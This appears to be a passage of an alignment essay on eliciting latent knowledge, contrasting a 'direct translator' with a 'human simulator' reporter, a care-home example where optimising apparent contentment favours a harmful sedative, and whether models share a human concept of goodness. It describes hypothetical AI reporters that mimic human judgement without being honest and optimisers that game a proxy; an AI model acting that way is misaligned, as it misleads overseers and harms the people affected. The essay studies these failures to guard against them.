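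Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and find a possible failure for each. For example, someone could deliberately tamper with the vault and use those cases, correctly labelled, as training examples. This would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. The second reporter would still miss tampering that relied on physics nobody understands.

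Another remedy is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the direct translator's answers can differ between two situations that look the same to a person. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a human simulator could use the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the explanations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary more without being more honest.

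Penalising complexity is the remedy most closely related to human-likeness. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, however the AI system represents the world. The direct translator only has to convert the system's concepts into human ones. If the two sets of concepts are similar, the translator is simpler than the simulator and the penalty favours it, but if they are very different, the translator can become more complex, and the penalty then favours the simulator.

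Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, where models' concepts are alien, though they don't claim this will happen. They worry that a method that relies on familiar concepts could fail soon after models surpass people, leaving little time to find another. They consider a system that thinks only in terms of atoms, and one that predicts society using principles that never mention what individuals believe. They worry most about differences from human thinking that are too messy to describe neatly. In 2021, they thought language models might already be thinking partly in ways that have no short explanation in human terms.

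A direct translator only needs the system's knowledge to be enough to determine the answer, which is a much weaker requirement than a crisp or human-like feature. Suppose the system has no separate feature for the diamond and records only what is at each point in space. The translator can still check every point, find the diamond and report whether it is in the vault.

Christiano and colleagues' broader plan also doesn't need a concept of goodness. It relies on questions with clear factual answers, such as whether people are alive and whether the cameras are working. People would use the answers to choose which future versions of themselves they would trust to make later decisions. Those future selves would choose in the same way, and so on. This leaves hard moral questions to people who have had longer to think. The plan assumes that AI systems can keep people safe in the meantime without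 falling behind less cautious competitors. Small errors could also build up over many steps, though Christiano and colleagues point out that people already run this risk when they make choices that shape who they become.

This makes the plan less demanding than retargeting a model at human values. The plan needs concepts such as people, diamonds and cameras, which are among the inputs that Wentworth was fairly confident are natural.

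### Two models that agree on every ordinary case

A model can agree with people on familiar cases even if its concept is of what looks good rather than what is good. Suppose two models evaluate plans for a care home. Model 1 scores a plan by how much it improves the residents' wellbeing, and Model 2 by how content the residents appear. Ordinary plans, such as hiring more nurses or serving better food, improve both equally, so the models give them identical scores, and people agree with those scores.

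Suppose a planner has 100 units of money to spend. Each unit spent on ordinary care raises both wellbeing and apparent contentment by 1. A new sedative makes residents smile and say they are happy but damages their health. Each unit spent on it raises apparent contentment by 3 and lowers wellbeing by 1.

| Plan | Model 1's score (wellbeing) | Model 2's score (apparent contentment) |
|---|---|---|
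| 50 units on care | 50 | 50 |
| 100 units on care | 100 | 100 |
| 100 units on the sedative | −100 | 300 |

If the planner considers only ordinary care, it makes the same choice with either model. If it also considers the sedative, Model 2 leads it to spend everything on the drug. Model 2 is the same in both cases, but the sedative increases apparent contentment without a matching increase in wellbeing.

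If a model matches people on all of 10,000 randomly chosen ordinary cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such cases is below about 0.03%. That may be good enough for a model that gives advice on everyday questions.

It is much less reassuring when the model guides a search. Even at the same error rate, a search through a million plans could include up to 300 that the model scores wrongly. A planner that picks the highest-scoring plan will tend to pick one whose score is too high. The error rate may also change, because a powerful search can produce plans unlike any of the 10,000 cases.

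Adding a second model doesn't solve this. Wellbeing and apparent contentment are equal on the ordinary plans, so agreement on those plans can't show which quantity any of the models represents, however many there are. A second model is more useful when Model 1 and Model 2 score the sedative plan very differently, because developers then know to investigate before anyone carries it out. But if both models track apparent contentment, developers would get no such warning, and models trained on similar data could easily share that error.

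The investigators also need the relevant facts. If they see only a video of smiling residents, they will side with Model 2. To judge the plan correctly, they have to learn about the sedative and its effects, which is the kind of information a direct translator would provide.

### Whether learners share a concept of goodness

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies a similar argument to real models. It reports that some people take the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 as a sign that training can find a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If so, handing important decisions over to AI systems would be more likely to turn out well, and holding back, or retraining models towards narrower human goals, might even have a downside.

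The essay also raises the worry that humans and AIs may instead share the concept of goodness only under particular conditions. Their concepts could then agree in a great many cases and still diverge under strong optimisation, as image classifiers' concept of an apple diverges from ours. If so, Opus 3 could be genuinely good, but it would be risky to rely on its concept as the goal of a powerful system. Further reinforcement learning would also be risky, because it is a form of optimisation. The essay leaves open which view is right.

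One commenter guessed that the human concept of "good" isn't a natural abstraction. Another argued from evolutionary psychology that human moral instincts are adaptations to living in large groups of mostly unrelated people. On this view, different human cultures would share the idea of good, but intelligent creatures that lived socially like ants might not. A third asked whether we should therefore expect language models, which have no such history, to have a substantially different concept.

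One reply to the evolutionary argument is that a model might learn what people mean by "good" without having a social primate's instincts. People are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic, yet they understand both ideas. This reply weakens the evolutionary argument, but it also supports Hubinger's point that a model can understand a value without being motivated by it.

The more hopeful answer is that a model can learn the concept of goodness from human data even if goodness isn't natural. Moral concepts could be like the concepts of money and promises, which the essay expects learners to pick up from such data. People constantly write about what they owe one another, and a model has to follow those discussions to predict the text.

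I think this reply is plausible as far as it goes.

 

Training on human text makes a model likely to have some concept of goodness, but the text also supplies similar concepts, such as what people call good, what a particular group approves of and what sounds good in an argument. Knowing what people would say often helps a model predict text, so these concepts may be at least as easy to find in the model as goodness itself. Developers would still have to tell goodness apart from them.

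### Testing a moral concept

The impression that Opus 3 has a good concept of goodness comes from its behaviour, and behaviour alone can't distinguish between these neighbouring concepts in cases where they lead to the same behaviour. Measuring a model's internal representations could help, but each kind of measurement tests a different sense of human-likeness.

A linear probe that separates acts people approve of from acts they condemn tests whether the model has a direction that people could name. In the care home, such a probe would succeed on both models. Researchers can test similarity by asking people and models which of three moral situations is the odd one out, but both models would give the same result if the situations were all ordinary. Changing one fact at a time tests whether the model relies on the same evidence as people. This could expose Model 2 only if the test included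 a case where residents look happy but are not.

A more demanding test would search for such cases automatically. Researchers could look for the plans that most strongly activate the direction that seems to represent goodness, then ask fully informed people to judge them. If the direction represents something close to human goodness, people should still approve of the plans as the search becomes more powerful. If it represents apparent contentment, the search should eventually find something like the sedative.
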